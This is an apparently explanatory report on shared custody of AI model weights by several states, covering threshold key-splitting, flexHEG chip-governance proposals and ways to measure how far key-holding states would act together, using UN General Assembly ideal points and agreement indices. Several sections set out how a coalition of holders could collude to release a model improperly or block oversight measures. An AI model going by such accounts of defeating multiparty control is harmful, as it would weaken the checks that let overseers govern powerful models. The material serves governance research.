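# Measuring How Far States Holding Keys to an AI Model Would Act Together, Using UN Votes, Alliances and Sanctions

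## Shared keys, quorums and why agreement between holders matters

Under joint custody of an AI model, several states control access to the model's weights, and none of them can run the model alone. *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes weights as the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Encryption makes a copy useless without a key, and cryptographers can split the key into shares, one for each state, so that a set number of states must contribute their shares before the model will run. Each state with a share is a key-holder, and the number of states required is the quorum.

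How much protection a quorum gives depends on whether the states decide separately, which is a political matter. If six governments always follow one another's lead, their six approvals amount to one decision. Political scientists have long kept records of which states act together, including votes in the United Nations General Assembly, alliance treaties and sanctions coalitions. These records allow a rough estimate of how many independent decisions a panel of key-holders would make.

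A recent event gives states a reason to want a share of control. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how firms and public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost access. The paper proposes negotiated access guarantees and pooled regional capability, not shared keys, but the episode illustrates what sole control by one state allows.

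### How a key splits into shares

The basic tool is secret sharing. *Secret Sharing in 5G-MEC* (2025) defines it as a dealer turning a secret into n shares, one per party, so that qualified sets of parties can reconstruct the secret and other sets cannot. In the threshold version, any k parties qualify, where k is more than 1 and at most n. In the best-known construction, Shamir's, the dealer picks a random polynomial curve of degree k − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each party one point on it. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and k points fix a curve of degree k − 1, so any k parties can find the curve and read off the secret. A group with only k − 1 points can draw a curve through them for every possible secret, so it learns nothing about the real one.

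A dealer who knows the whole secret would be a problem among rival governments, but newer schemes do without one. In the multiparty encryption that *HE-OFT* (2026) builds on, the parties combine their shares into a collective public key, and no party ever forms the secret key. Decryption requires any t of the N parties. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), commercial custody of digital currencies already works in a similar way, with a threshold of the parties needed to produce a signature and none of them reconstructing the key. Running a whole AI model this way is much harder. The survey cites a leading framework that takes roughly five minutes to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) from LLaMA-7B, a small model by current standards. A panel of states would more plausibly use its quorum to unlock the weights inside tamper-resistant hardware.

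Splitting a key into shares ensures that too few shares reveal nothing about it, but does not stop the holders of enough shares from combining them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists non-collusion among the parties as an assumption of multiparty computation, with the tolerable number of colluders depending on the protocol. When states hold the shares, making that assumption means predicting their foreign policy.

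### The two critical sizes

Under an m-of-n quorum, n holders have one share each and any m shares are enough to use the key. Two numbers follow.

The first is the minimum size of a colluding coalition, a group that can use the key without the others' consent. This is m, since any m shares suffice.

The second is the size of a blocking coalition, a group that can prevent use by withholding its shares. If b holders withhold, n − b shares remain. Use is impossible when n − b is less than m, that is, when b is greater than n − m. The smallest blocking coalition therefore has n − m + 1 holders.

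The number of holders needed to collude and the number needed to block always add up to n + 1, where n is the total number of holders. Raising the threshold therefore makes collusion harder and blocking easier by the same amount. With nine holders, a 9-of-9 rule requires all nine to collude but lets any one of them block. A 5-of-9 rule requires five holders for either. A 3-of-9 rule requires seven holders to block but lets any three use the model as they please.

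### Proposals for control by several states

Published proposals differ in what they lock and who must agree to unlock it. Most concern chips or training runs and include model weights as one application.

The strictest rule is unanimity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes multi-signature control, in which chips would start a workload only when all parties have signed it cryptographically. The paper's precedent is the permissive action link, a device that requires several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. It presents the idea as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. The main political risk it describes is that every party with a veto gains enormous power, and well-meant vetoes have obstructed desirable projects before. Its discussion of multiparty control does not cover whether the parties might vote together.

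A series of reports proposes a more flexible design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each flexHEG is an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does and can enforce rules on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) leaves open who makes the rules, from the chip's owner up to a quorum of states. In the international version, some key states or a large majority of participants would have to sign each rule update. Licences for particular operations could require signatures from all of a set of governments, a majority of them, or any one of them. The devices could also encrypt a model's weights before they leave the chip, so that only approved devices can decrypt them.

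*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third report in the series, covers the politics in the most depth. It starts with a scheme in which a small set of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, must all sign a rule update. Updates expire after a set period, such as three months, and a smaller fraction of approvers can extend the old rules if talks stall. The main alternative is a vote in which an update needs k of n votes to pass.

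Aarne and Petrie recognize that holders may act together. They warn that if a major state lacks enough votes to block, the others could collude against it, for instance by throttling a type of chip used mostly by that state. They also expect a state with several votes to make its representatives vote as a bloc. In their example with three approvers, more than half must sign an extension, so two can withhold their signatures and make demands of the third. This matches the formula above, which gives a blocking size of 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 for a 2-of-3 scheme. Their general statement puts the blocking share at n − k votes, which is one too few because the remaining k votes are enough to approve. More importantly, they offer no way to judge which approvers would collude or how often, and no measure of correlation between them.

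Model locking comes closest to a shared key for weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes chips that encrypt the weights during training, so that nobody can deploy the model elsewhere until a central or multilateral body issues a decryption key. In a more advanced version, several parties would jointly authorise the release. The paper sets no quorum for that version and does not discuss whether the parties' decisions would be linked. It also notes that locking does not stop the laboratory that trained a model from misusing it internally.

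In his talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, who co-wrote the first flexHEG report, says he wants a quorum that can change its own rules, so that a scheme begun by one state or a few could widen later without new hardware. He also suggests weights that nobody can run until they have been sent, in cryptographic form, to all parties to an agreement. He does not discuss correlation between key holders, which matters more with such a quorum because a colluding coalition could change the threshold as well as use the model.

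None of this has been put into practice. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists shared model governance among the unsolved technical problems of securing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates multiparty control of training runs as speculative and reports that no prototype exists. Its open questions include how to manage the keys, what should happen when a signatory does not respond, and who chooses the signatories. When discussing how to switch chips off remotely, it also mentions schemes that would require consensus among "multiple independent jurisdictions". That presupposes the jurisdictions are independent, which needs testing. A search found no published estimates of how far states would act together as key-holders, so any figure for a particular panel is illustrative and relies on methods borrowed from other fields.

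### An example panel of nine states

The worked examples that follow use a hypothetical panel of nine key-holders: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, China, Russia, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Each holds one share, and the rule is 6-of-9, so any six holders can collude and any four can block. Neither the membership nor the threshold comes from the proposals above. The panel is useful because it includes close allies, open rivals and states that belong to neither camp.

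Under this rule, it takes at least four states to shut the model down and at least six to take it over. The United States and its three treaty allies on the panel already make four. If they would reliably withhold their keys together, a shutdown might need only one shared decision. A coalition's nominal size is the number of holders in it, counted as if each decided alone, so this coalition's nominal size is four. Its decision count, the smallest number of separate decisions by blocs or states that will form it, might be only one. The two measures are equal when every holder decides alone.

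### What correlation does to two holders

Suppose two states hold keys, and each has a 20% chance of refusing a given request. If they decide independently, the chance that both refuse is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they always make the same decision, both refuse whenever one does, so the chance is 20%, five times as high, even though each state's own chance of refusing is the same.

Between these extremes lies the pairwise correlation, written ρ, which measures how strongly two holders' decisions move together across situations, from −1 to 1. For two holders who each refuse with probability p,

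P(both refuse) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two holders each refuse with probability p = 0.2, the probability that both refuse is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their refusals. With a correlation of 0.5, both would refuse 12% of the time, three times the 4% expected if they decided independently.

| Correlation | Both refuse | Exactly one refuses | Neither refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 32% | 64% |
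| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 72% |
| 1 (always match) | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Whether it is harmful for two holders to always make the same decision depends on how many shares are needed to run the model. Suppose each holder has a 20% chance of refusing. If either share is enough (strictly, the shares are then just two copies of the key), use is blocked only when both holders refuse, and the chance of that is 4% if they decide independently and 20% if they always match. If both shares are needed, one refusal blocks use, so matching lowers the chance of a block from 36% to 20% and makes the model more available. However, matching also makes improper use more likely under this two-share rule. If each holder has a 20% chance of joining an improper use, matching raises the chance that both join from 4% to 20%.

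Key holders can make the same decision without conspiring. Allies consult, weaker states defer to patrons, and a common shock, such as a war or a leaked safety test, can lead states that seldom agree to decide the same way at once. A quorum is also meant to produce some agreement. If every holder refuses a request because it is plainly dangerous, their decisions are highly correlated and the rule has worked. Agreement becomes a problem when holders follow one another regardless of the merits, because the extra signatures then add no extra judgement.

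### Withholding a share and joining an improper release

The 20% figures above covered two different acts, refusing a request and joining an improper use, and there is little reason to expect states to align equally on both.

A government can easily withhold its signature, give a respectable reason or none, and change its mind the next day. States with opposed aims may block the same model without coordinating, as China and the United States might if each expected it to help the other. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign updates.

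Improper release occurs when a coalition of holders colludes to use the key against the agreement and without the other holders' consent. At least m holders must actively take part, and they must trust one another to go through with it and perhaps to keep quiet. Aarne and Petrie describe a close analogue, in which a small group of approvers publicly agrees to stricter rules and then secretly signs an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Release may also be irreversible. In the scheme that *HE-OFT* uses, a quorum can convert an encrypted result so that only one chosen party can decrypt it. If the result were a model's weights, that party would need no further permission to use them, and the holders could not recall its copy by a later vote.

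Two allies might both withhold their keys in nearly every crisis and still disagree about a secret release, which would put both in breach of treaty. Two governments that often disagree in public might also share an interest in using a model that the rest of the panel wants to keep locked. Each pair of holders therefore has two correlations, one for withholding and one for improper release, and evidence about the first may be weak evidence about the second.

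## Estimating a state's position from its General Assembly votes

All nine states on the example panel vote in the General Assembly on the same texts and the same days, so its votes are a natural place to start comparing which states align. The raw record is publicly available in the UN Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations General Assembly voting data* (2025), which covers December 1946 to September 2025.

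The General Assembly's voting record can be laid out as a table with a row for every resolution, a column for every state, and a yes, a no or an abstention in each cell. Chupilkin (2026) picks out the five rows below in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*. The paper rebuilds the method that political scientists use for states in order to place four AI systems among them, by having each system vote on 5,555 contested resolutions.

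| Resolution | Yes–no–abstain | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to food (2020) | 187–2–0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arms race in outer space (2024) | 128–50–8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Palestinian self-determination (2024) | 172–7–8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eradicating rural poverty (2024) | 129–52–1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Palestinian and Syrian natural resources (2024) | 162–8–10 | No | Yes | Yes |

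The vote totals suggest that the five votes are not equally informative about states' positions, even though the rows are identical for these three states. Counting matching votes would treat each row as an equal sign of distance between Washington and the other two. Only one other state joined the United States in voting against the right to food, so that vote separates two states from the other 187 but doesn't show how those 187 differ from one another. The rural poverty vote split the Assembly 129 to 52, so it helps distinguish between far more states.

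Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, proposed a model that accounts for such differences between resolutions. For every session, it gives each state a position, called its ideal point, on a single line. They interpret the line as measuring states' stances toward the US-led liberal order, with the United States near the top.

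Estimates of a state's position omit part of the General Assembly's record. Decisions made by consensus leave no individual votes. Researchers drop unanimous roll calls because they show no differences between states, and Chupilkin treats an absence as missing data, not as an abstention.

### The equations

For state i in session t, voting on resolution v, the model supposes an underlying level of support that nobody observes:

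Zᵢₜᵥ = βᵥθᵢₜ + εᵢₜᵥ

Here θ is the state's ideal point in that session, and β is the resolution's discrimination, meaning how strongly a state's position on the line affects its support for the resolution. The error term ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution and represents everything else that affected the vote, such as a late instruction from the capital or an objection to one paragraph.

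Two cutpoints, c₁ and c₂, turn support into a vote. The state votes no if Z falls below c₁, abstains if Z lies between c₁ and c₂, and votes yes if Z is above c₂. Writing Φ(x) for the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, the probabilities are:

P(no) = Φ(c₁ − βθ)

P(abstain) = Φ(c₂ − βθ) − Φ(c₁ − βθ)

P(yes) = 1 − Φ(c₂ − βθ)

Each resolution has its own β and cutpoints. A resolution that nearly every state supports has low cutpoints. When β is negative, states high on the line tend to oppose the resolution. When β is close to zero, a state's position has almost no effect on its vote, so the vote adds almost nothing to the estimate of that position.

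The model also assumes that an abstention always ranks between no and yes, though the cutpoints let its place vary between resolutions. That is often reasonable, since a government may abstain to soften a refusal, but it may also abstain to stay out of a quarrel altogether. Goplerud's *A Unified Framework for Ideal Point Estimation* uses abstentions in the Assembly as the main example for a method that can treat the three answers as ordered or unordered categories.

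### One resolution worked by hand

In an invented example, a resolution has β = −1, c₁ = −1.5 and c₂ = −0.5, and two states have positions of 2.2 and 0.1. These positions are realistic, since Chupilkin's figures for his AI systems, and for their distances from the states, imply 2001–2025 averages of about 2.24 for the United States and 0.07 for Russia.

For the state at 2.2, βθ is −2.2. It votes no if Z is below −1.5, which happens when the random error is below 0.7. The chance of that is Φ(0.7), or 76%. It votes yes only if the error exceeds 1.7, which has a 4% chance. The remaining 20% is the chance that it abstains.

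For the state at 0.1, βθ is −0.1. It votes no if the error is below −1.4, which has an 8% chance, and yes if the error is above −0.4, which has a 66% chance. The table repeats the calculation with the same cutpoints and much weaker discrimination.

| Discrimination | State's position | No | Abstain | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = −1 | 2.2 | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| β = −1 | 0.1 | 8% | 26% | 66% |
| β = −0.2 | 2.2 | 14% | 33% | 52% |
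| β = −0.2 | 0.1 | 7% | 25% | 68% |

Estimation reverses this calculation, inferring a state's position from its votes. If β = −1, a state at 2.2 is about nine times as likely to vote no as one at 0.1, so a no vote raises the estimate of a state's position substantially. If β = −0.2, it is only about twice as likely, so a no vote raises the estimate slightly.

The discriminations (β) and cutpoints are also unknown. A sampling program draws thousands of sets of positions, discriminations and cutpoints, favouring sets that would make the actual votes likely. A state's estimated ideal point is the average of its drawn positions, and their spread gives the uncertainty.

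The votes alone do not determine the scale or direction of the line. Doubling every θ and halving every β leaves each product βθ, and so each probability, unchanged, as does reversing the signs of both. Chupilkin therefore rescales each draw so that the positions have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and sets the direction so that the United States is above Russia on average. A distance of 1 between two key-holders is then one standard deviation of the positions.

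### Linking one year to the next

Estimates made separately for each year would not be comparable, because the agenda changes. If one year had many resolutions on a subject where the United States stands almost alone, the country would look more isolated even if its policy had not changed.

Part of the remedy is an assumption that states move gradually. Chen, Montgomery and Garnett (2025), in *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model*, write the usual version as a random walk, in which this year's position comes from a normal distribution centred on last year's:

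θᵢₜ ~ N(θᵢ,ₜ₋₁, σ²)

A small σ² makes a state's estimated position change smoothly over time, while a large one allows it to jump. But smoothing cannot show whether a state voted differently because its position changed or because this year's resolution was harder to support than last year's.

Resolutions that the Assembly votes on repeatedly, in nearly the same words, can show whether a state's position has changed. The model gives each repeat the same β and cutpoints as the original, so a changed vote can only come from random error or a change in the state's position. If the invented resolution above returned a year later and the state at 0.1 voted no instead of yes, random error could easily be the reason, since that state has an 8% chance of voting no each time. A series of switches in the same direction would be much harder to attribute to chance.

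Bailey and colleagues found 799 such pairs among 5,132 contested roll calls from 1946 to 2012. The files now public contain 753 of them. For his own run, which extends to 2025, Chupilkin matched resolutions by comparing their texts automatically. He notes that nobody has checked those matches by hand as carefully as the originals.

Erik Voeten, who maintains the database of ideal points, calls the repeated texts "a kind of glue" in Good Authority's *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (2026). A simple agreement rate has nothing equivalent. Suppose two states vote alike on 60 of 100 resolutions one year and on 45 of the same 100 the next. The drop is the same whether the first state changed fifteen votes or the second did. To find out which state moved, one has to compare each state's votes with its own earlier votes.

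### How good the estimates are

According to Bailey and colleagues, their estimates separate real shifts in foreign policy from noise better than older measures of voting similarity. They also found the estimates less sensitive to changes in the agenda, easier to compare across time and strongly correlated with measures of liberalism. They found that the choice of measure affects conclusions about the democratic peace, the proposition that democracies rarely fight each other. The comparison shows that the scores summarize foreign-policy positions better than the older measures, but two states holding keys could have similar positions and still never act together.

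The results are at least reproducible. When Chupilkin re-estimated the original model from the public files, his estimates correlated at 0.987 with the published ones across 9,116 country-session pairs. The average gap was 0.113 standard deviations, which is small compared with the distance between the United States and Russia but large enough to reverse the order of two states with similar positions.

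His newer run also shows where the estimates are weakest. He ran the sampling program four times independently, and by the usual test the runs settled on the same values for 87.3% of the discrimination parameters. The failures were mostly resolutions whose votes carried little information. A state's position is also hard to estimate when it has few recorded votes. In the session that began in 1991, the archive has 71 Soviet votes and only one Russian vote. An estimate of Russia's position from that one vote would have rested almost entirely on assumptions, so Chupilkin used the Soviet position for that year.

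The published dataset comes in several versions. One series uses only votes on the final passage of resolutions and, in the July 2025 file, covers 1946 to 2024. Another adds votes on paragraphs, motions and amendments, which provide more data but in some years include a very large number of votes on a single issue, such as the war in Gaza. Both are organized by calendar year because sessions increasingly run into the next year. An older series organized by session is still available. The two newer series correlate at 0.985, but their estimates still typically differ by about 0.17 standard deviations, so analysts should not use smaller gaps between states to define blocs.

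A different weakness matters more for key-holders. The model treats the random errors of different states as independent, so that, once it has placed the states on the line, nothing further connects their votes. Gallop and Minhas, in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, object that ideal points discount what they call higher-order effects, meaning patterns of connection that go beyond any one pair of states. Suppose two governments both wait to see what a third will do on one particular resolution. If the third changes course, all three votes change together, and the model counts this as three separate accidents. Among key-holders, that is the kind of agreement that would make three signatures worth one. An ideal point can therefore show that two holders want similar things, but it is likely to understate how far they coordinate on a particular day. (Vote trading and outside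 pressure, which a later section takes up, complicate this further.)

### When one line is not enough

A single line also forces every disagreement into one order. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, tested whether the votes call for a second dimension. With two, the equation becomes:

Z = β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + ε

A state's position on the second dimension can matter a great deal. Two states could both sit at 0.1 on the first dimension but at +1 and −1 on the second. On a resolution with β₁ = 0, β₂ = 1 and cutpoints of −0.5 and 0.5, the state at +1 would vote yes with a probability of 69% and the state at −1 with a probability of 7%, even though a one-dimensional map would place them at the same point.

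Bailey and Voeten found a stable second dimension from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, which was the conflict between North and South. The Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77, two large groupings of mostly developing countries, shaped it heavily through their power over the agenda. Outside that period the second dimension was sometimes important, but it was neither stable nor easy to interpret. Bailey and Voeten conclude that the one-dimensional estimates lose little explanatory value in most applications, and illustrate this by relating changes in ideal points to militarised disputes between states.

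This is a reason not to use the whole record since 1946 for the example panel. India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia all belong to the Group of 77, and votes from its most active decades would reflect a division that no longer shapes Assembly voting in the same way. The sensible default is to use recent votes and estimate positions on one dimension. Bailey and Voeten add that researchers interested in a particular issue, such as the Middle East, human rights or arms control, may be better off with estimates based only on votes on that issue. The release of a powerful AI model is arguably closer to arms control than to most of the Assembly's business, so a panel's designers would have reason to estimate positions separately from arms control votes and check whether the same states still have similar positions.

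### Who moved in 2025

The difference between agreement and position became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026. *Mapping the New Geopolitical Axis* (2026) announced a white paper by the research company Focaldata on how Donald Trump's second term was reshaping alliances. Focaldata places each state on a scale from −1 (the United States) to +1 (China), using a weighted correlation of UN votes since 1992. It counts states below −0.3 as aligned with the United States and those above 0.3 as aligned with China.

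The Guardian mapped the results, using arrows to show states whose votes moved closer to China's between 2024 and 2025. The newspaper, quoted in FlowingData (2026), described the world's centre of gravity as closer to Beijing than at any other point this century. Semafor's *Global powers pivot toward China, report shows* (2026) took the same view, and added that diplomats from the fastest-growing economies in particular were voting more with China.

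Voeten replied in Good Authority that the arrows showed other states moving when it was the United States that had moved. He checked which states had changed their vote on the same resolution from one year to the next. The United States had switched on 12 resolutions, more than in any previous year. In Trump's first term it switched on 4 in 2018 and 3 in 2019, and the Biden administration reversed five of those seven changes in 2021. By his count, 104 countries, including the main American allies, switched on none, and most of the others changed one or two votes. Argentina was the only other state that stood out.

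Voeten's analysis is much better evidence of which states moved. Focaldata's scale runs from the United States' voting record to China's, so when the United States changes its votes, states that have changed none of theirs move towards the Chinese end. If a state had voted with the United States on 50 of 100 resolutions, and the United States then reversed its vote on 12 of those 50, their agreement would fall to 38 even though the other state had changed nothing. Even the Guardian's account, as quoted by FlowingData, fits Voeten's reading. It reports that the number of countries strongly aligned with the United States collapsed while China kept the allies it had. A general movement towards China should have increased the number aligned with it.

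His case still has gaps. He counts 12 switches but doesn't give the number of repeated resolutions on which a state could have switched, so the rate of switching is unknown. His example of an American vote against a resolution on eradicating rural poverty is also doubtful, because the table at the start of this section shows the United States voting no on such a resolution in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. That example may show the administration's reasoning better than it shows a change of vote. Repeated resolutions also cannot settle how states responded to new questions, or what the opinion surveys in Focaldata's analysis show about the public mood in Europe.

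The 104 states that never switched their votes also pose a problem for the model. In the worked example, a state that stayed at 2.2 would still change its vote between two identical resolutions about 38% of the time, because the model draws a new random error for each vote. Sharper resolutions would lower that figure, but so many states without a single switch suggests that governments mostly look up last year's vote and repeat it. If so, a repeated vote contains less new information than the model assumes, and the model's margins of uncertainty are probably too narrow. A switch would also be more informative, because a government had to decide to make it.

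The line cannot represent some voting patterns. On 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of Russia's full-scale invasion, the Assembly voted on a Ukrainian resolution calling for an end to the war. The United States voted against it alongside Russia, Belarus and North Korea, while China and Iran abstained (Stallard, 2025, *Xi and Putin vie to exploit the second Trump age*). In the model, the chance of a no vote can only rise or only fall along the line. If states at two separated positions oppose a resolution and the states between them support it, no value of β fits well, and the best available value is often close to zero. The vote then barely affects anyone's ideal point. The 2025 vote may therefore barely change the estimated distance between the United States and Russia, even though they voted together.

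### What an extreme American estimate does to distances

Voeten reports that the 2025 record is so anomalous that the model moves the American ideal point towards "outer space", with Israel and Argentina following most closely. To see why from the equations, suppose a state votes no on 20 resolutions, each with the same parameters as the invented one above.

| Position | Chance of a no on one resolution | Chance of 20 noes in 20 votes |
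|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 76% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 93% | 25% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 99.5% |

These votes make a position of 2.2 very unlikely, but they hardly distinguish 4 from 5 and would fit 10 just as well. Once a state opposes nearly everything that divides the Assembly, further opposition cannot show how extreme its position is. The smoothing assumption is then the main thing that keeps the estimate from becoming ever more extreme.

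The random walk constrains the estimate for the latest year least, because that year has only one neighbour while a year in the middle of the series has two. Given its neighbours, a middle year has a variance of σ²/2 and the last year has the full σ². Chen and colleagues describe a similar fault in the best-known scores of this type, which rate the ideology of US Supreme Court justices and can produce extreme values at the end of a justice's career. The American figure for 2025 is therefore provisional, and votes from later years could pull it back considerably.

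More informative votes would also improve the estimates. Shengkuo Hu, Courtenay Monroe and Nathan Monroe, in *Using Committee Amendments to Improve Estimates of State Foreign Policy Preferences* (2024), argue that the preferences a state reveals depend on the voting procedure. They found that votes on amendments in committee give more precise scores for states away from the centre. A government that rejects every final text may still accept some amendments and refuse others, which helps to locate its position.

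An analyst has to decide how to use the distances between positions. Suppose the American position moves from 2.2 to a hypothetical 4.0, while an ally stays at 1.0 and Russia at 0.1.

| Pair | Distance with the United States at 2.2 | Distance with the United States at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| United States and ally | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| United States and Russia | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Ally and Russia | 0.9 | 0.9 |

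Every distance from the United States grows by 1.8, for allies and rivals alike. The ally's distance becomes two and a half times as large, while Russia's becomes less than twice as large. The nine-member panel has 36 pairs, 8 of which include the United States. All 8 of those distances grow if the other members lie below the United States on the line. The other 28 do not change.

The ally in this example was nearer to Russia than to the United States even before the shift, which is realistic. Chupilkin's averages imply that France lay somewhere between about 0.4 and 1.2 over 2001–2025, so on this scale it was probably closer to Russia than to the United States, its treaty ally. Distance between Assembly positions clearly measures something other than readiness to act together in a crisis, and an analyst who used it alone would have put France and the United States in separate groups long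 before 2025.

When one state's position shifts, rescaling can change the measured distances between states that did not move. Standardising across all 193 UN members in a single year does little harm, since the jump from 2.2 to 4.0 would shrink every other distance by about 3%. Dividing by the largest distance on the panel can distort the results much more. If similarity is 1 minus a pair's distance divided by the largest distance, and the largest is between the United States and Russia, then the similarity between the ally and Russia rises from 0.57 before the shift to 0.77 after it, making them look like partners even though neither has changed a vote. A fixed scale avoids this. It is also prudent to run any later calculation twice, once with the American position for 2025 and once with its average over earlier years, because a result that changes between the two depends on the least certain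 number in the dataset.

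## Measuring how far two states' votes agree beyond chance

Ideal points describe each state separately, but the danger to a quorum comes from states that act together. The raw agreement rate compares two states more directly. It is the share of resolutions on which both vote yes, both vote no or both abstain. *Taxonomies of Networks* (2010) uses this rate to build a network of states for each session from 1946 to 2008, and notes that agreement tends to be much higher in the Assembly than in either house of the US Congress.

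Few drafts that reach a vote in the General Assembly fail, so most states vote yes most of the time, and two governments that ignored each other would still vote the same way on most resolutions. To learn anything about the pair, an analyst has to account for the agreement that their separate voting habits would produce anyway.

### S, π and κ

For years the standard measure in international relations was S, which Signorino and Ritter introduced in 1999. With votes coded 1 for no, 2 for abstention and 3 for yes, it is

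S = 1 − 2D₀, where D₀ = Σ|x − y| / 2r

Here x and y are the two states' votes on a resolution, the sum covers all r resolutions, and D₀ is the observed disagreement. A yes against a no counts as a full disagreement, and an abstention against either counts as half. S ranges from −1 to 1.

*Choice or Circumstance?* (Häge, 2011) showed that S contains a fixed assumption about how often states disagree by chance. Chance-corrected measures have the form 1 − D₀/Dₑ, where D₀ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the two states voted independently. They equal 1 when the states always agree and 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts. S has this form with Dₑ always set to one half. That value fits two states that each choose between yes and no by tossing a fair coin, but it fits hardly any real pair.

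Häge proposed replacing S with two older measures, developed to check whether two people classify the same items alike. Both estimate Dₑ from the data. If yes and no are the only answers, and the two states say yes with frequencies a and b, then:

Scott's π: Dₑ = 2m(1 − m), where m = (a + b)/2

Cohen's κ: Dₑ = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Scott's π assumes that both states have the same underlying tendency to vote yes, estimated by averaging their shares of yes votes, while Cohen's κ allows each state a different tendency.

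Häge's worked example uses alliances with ten countries instead of votes. By convention, each state counts as its own ally, so state X has three ties and state Y has four.

| | Y allied | Y not allied |
|---|---|---|
| X allied | 1 | 2 |
| X not allied | 3 | 4 |

X and Y differ on five of the ten countries, so D₀ is 0.5 and S is 0. For κ, Dₑ = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, and κ = 1 − 0.5/0.46, or about −0.09. For π, m is 0.35 and Dₑ is 0.455, so π is about −0.10. Because both states have few allies, they would match by chance on slightly more than half the countries, mostly ones allied with neither. They match on exactly half, so both corrected measures are slightly negative.

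The gap can be much wider. In three more of Häge's examples, the two states always differ on 40% of countries.

| Shares of countries allied with X and Y | S | π | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% and 20% | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

When X and Y are each allied with 20% of countries and have no ally in common, they are as different as those percentages allow, yet S is still positive. When X is allied with 30% and Y with 70%, and every ally of X is also an ally of Y, they differ on as few countries as those percentages allow, and only κ accounts for this.

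In the Assembly the common answer is yes. Suppose two states each vote yes on 90% of resolutions and no on the rest. If they vote independently, both say yes 81% of the time and both say no 1% of the time, which already makes 82% agreement. If they actually agree on 92%, κ = 1 − 0.08/0.18, or about 0.56, while S is 0.84. The same 92% can mean very different things:

| Each state's share of yes votes | Agreement expected by chance | κ if they agree on 92% |
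|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.56 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.16 |
| 96% | 92.3% | −0.04 |

### Whether the correction improves the picture

As the main evidence, Häge uses alliance data from 1950 to 1990 to compare Britain's similarity scores with each of the other permanent members of the Security Council. On S, Britain was about as similar to the Soviet Union as to the United States, and in some years more similar to the Soviet Union. It was considerably more similar to China than to the United States throughout. On π and κ, Britain's scores with France and the United States stayed clearly positive, while those with China and the Soviet Union were negative for most of the period.

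The cause is the large number of countries with which neither state had an alliance. Miller's *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) reproduces an older example, Germany and Russia in 1914, which went to war that summer. Neither was allied with 13 of the 20 European states listed. If alliances are scored on a scale from 0 to 3, as Signorino and Ritter did, S is 0.40. With the same data and distances, κ is about −0.07.

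Häge admits that plausibility is a weak standard for judging a measure, and alliances have problems too. But he found that S scores also bunch near the top of the scale for Assembly votes, which would imply that almost all states have more interests in common than in conflict, while π and κ scores centre on zero. The choice of measure also affected a well-known result. When he added S to Gartzke's 2007 study of why wars begin, pairs with similar foreign policies appeared significantly more likely to go to war. When he used π or κ instead, the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

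Choosing between π and κ is harder, and Häge has argued for both. In 2011 he preferred π for Assembly votes because voting no is about as easy for a government as voting yes. A difference in how often two states vote no therefore probably reflects a real difference in policy, and should lower their agreement score. Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, preferred κ because the agenda also affects how often a state votes no.

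κ is the better choice for key-holders, for a reason outside the scope of both papers. The formula for two holders both refusing already includes each one's refusal rate. If the measure of association also penalised a difference in those rates, the calculation would count the difference twice.

### The alignment index of 2026

Benati and Capurri proposed another correction in 2026, which they call the alignment index, or A. Miller (2026), in *Compute Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity/Agreement*, the manual for a software package that includes it, describes it as S minus the value S would have if the two states voted independently. In the notation above:

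A = (1 − 2D₀) − (1 − 2Dₑ) = 2(Dₑ − D₀)

κ uses the same difference but divides it by Dₑ, so A = 2Dₑκ when both use the same distances. For the two states that vote yes 90% of the time and agree on 92%, A is 0.20 and κ is 0.56. If the two voted identically, κ would rise to 1 but A only to 0.36, because A measures the amount of agreement above chance, and there is little room above 82%.

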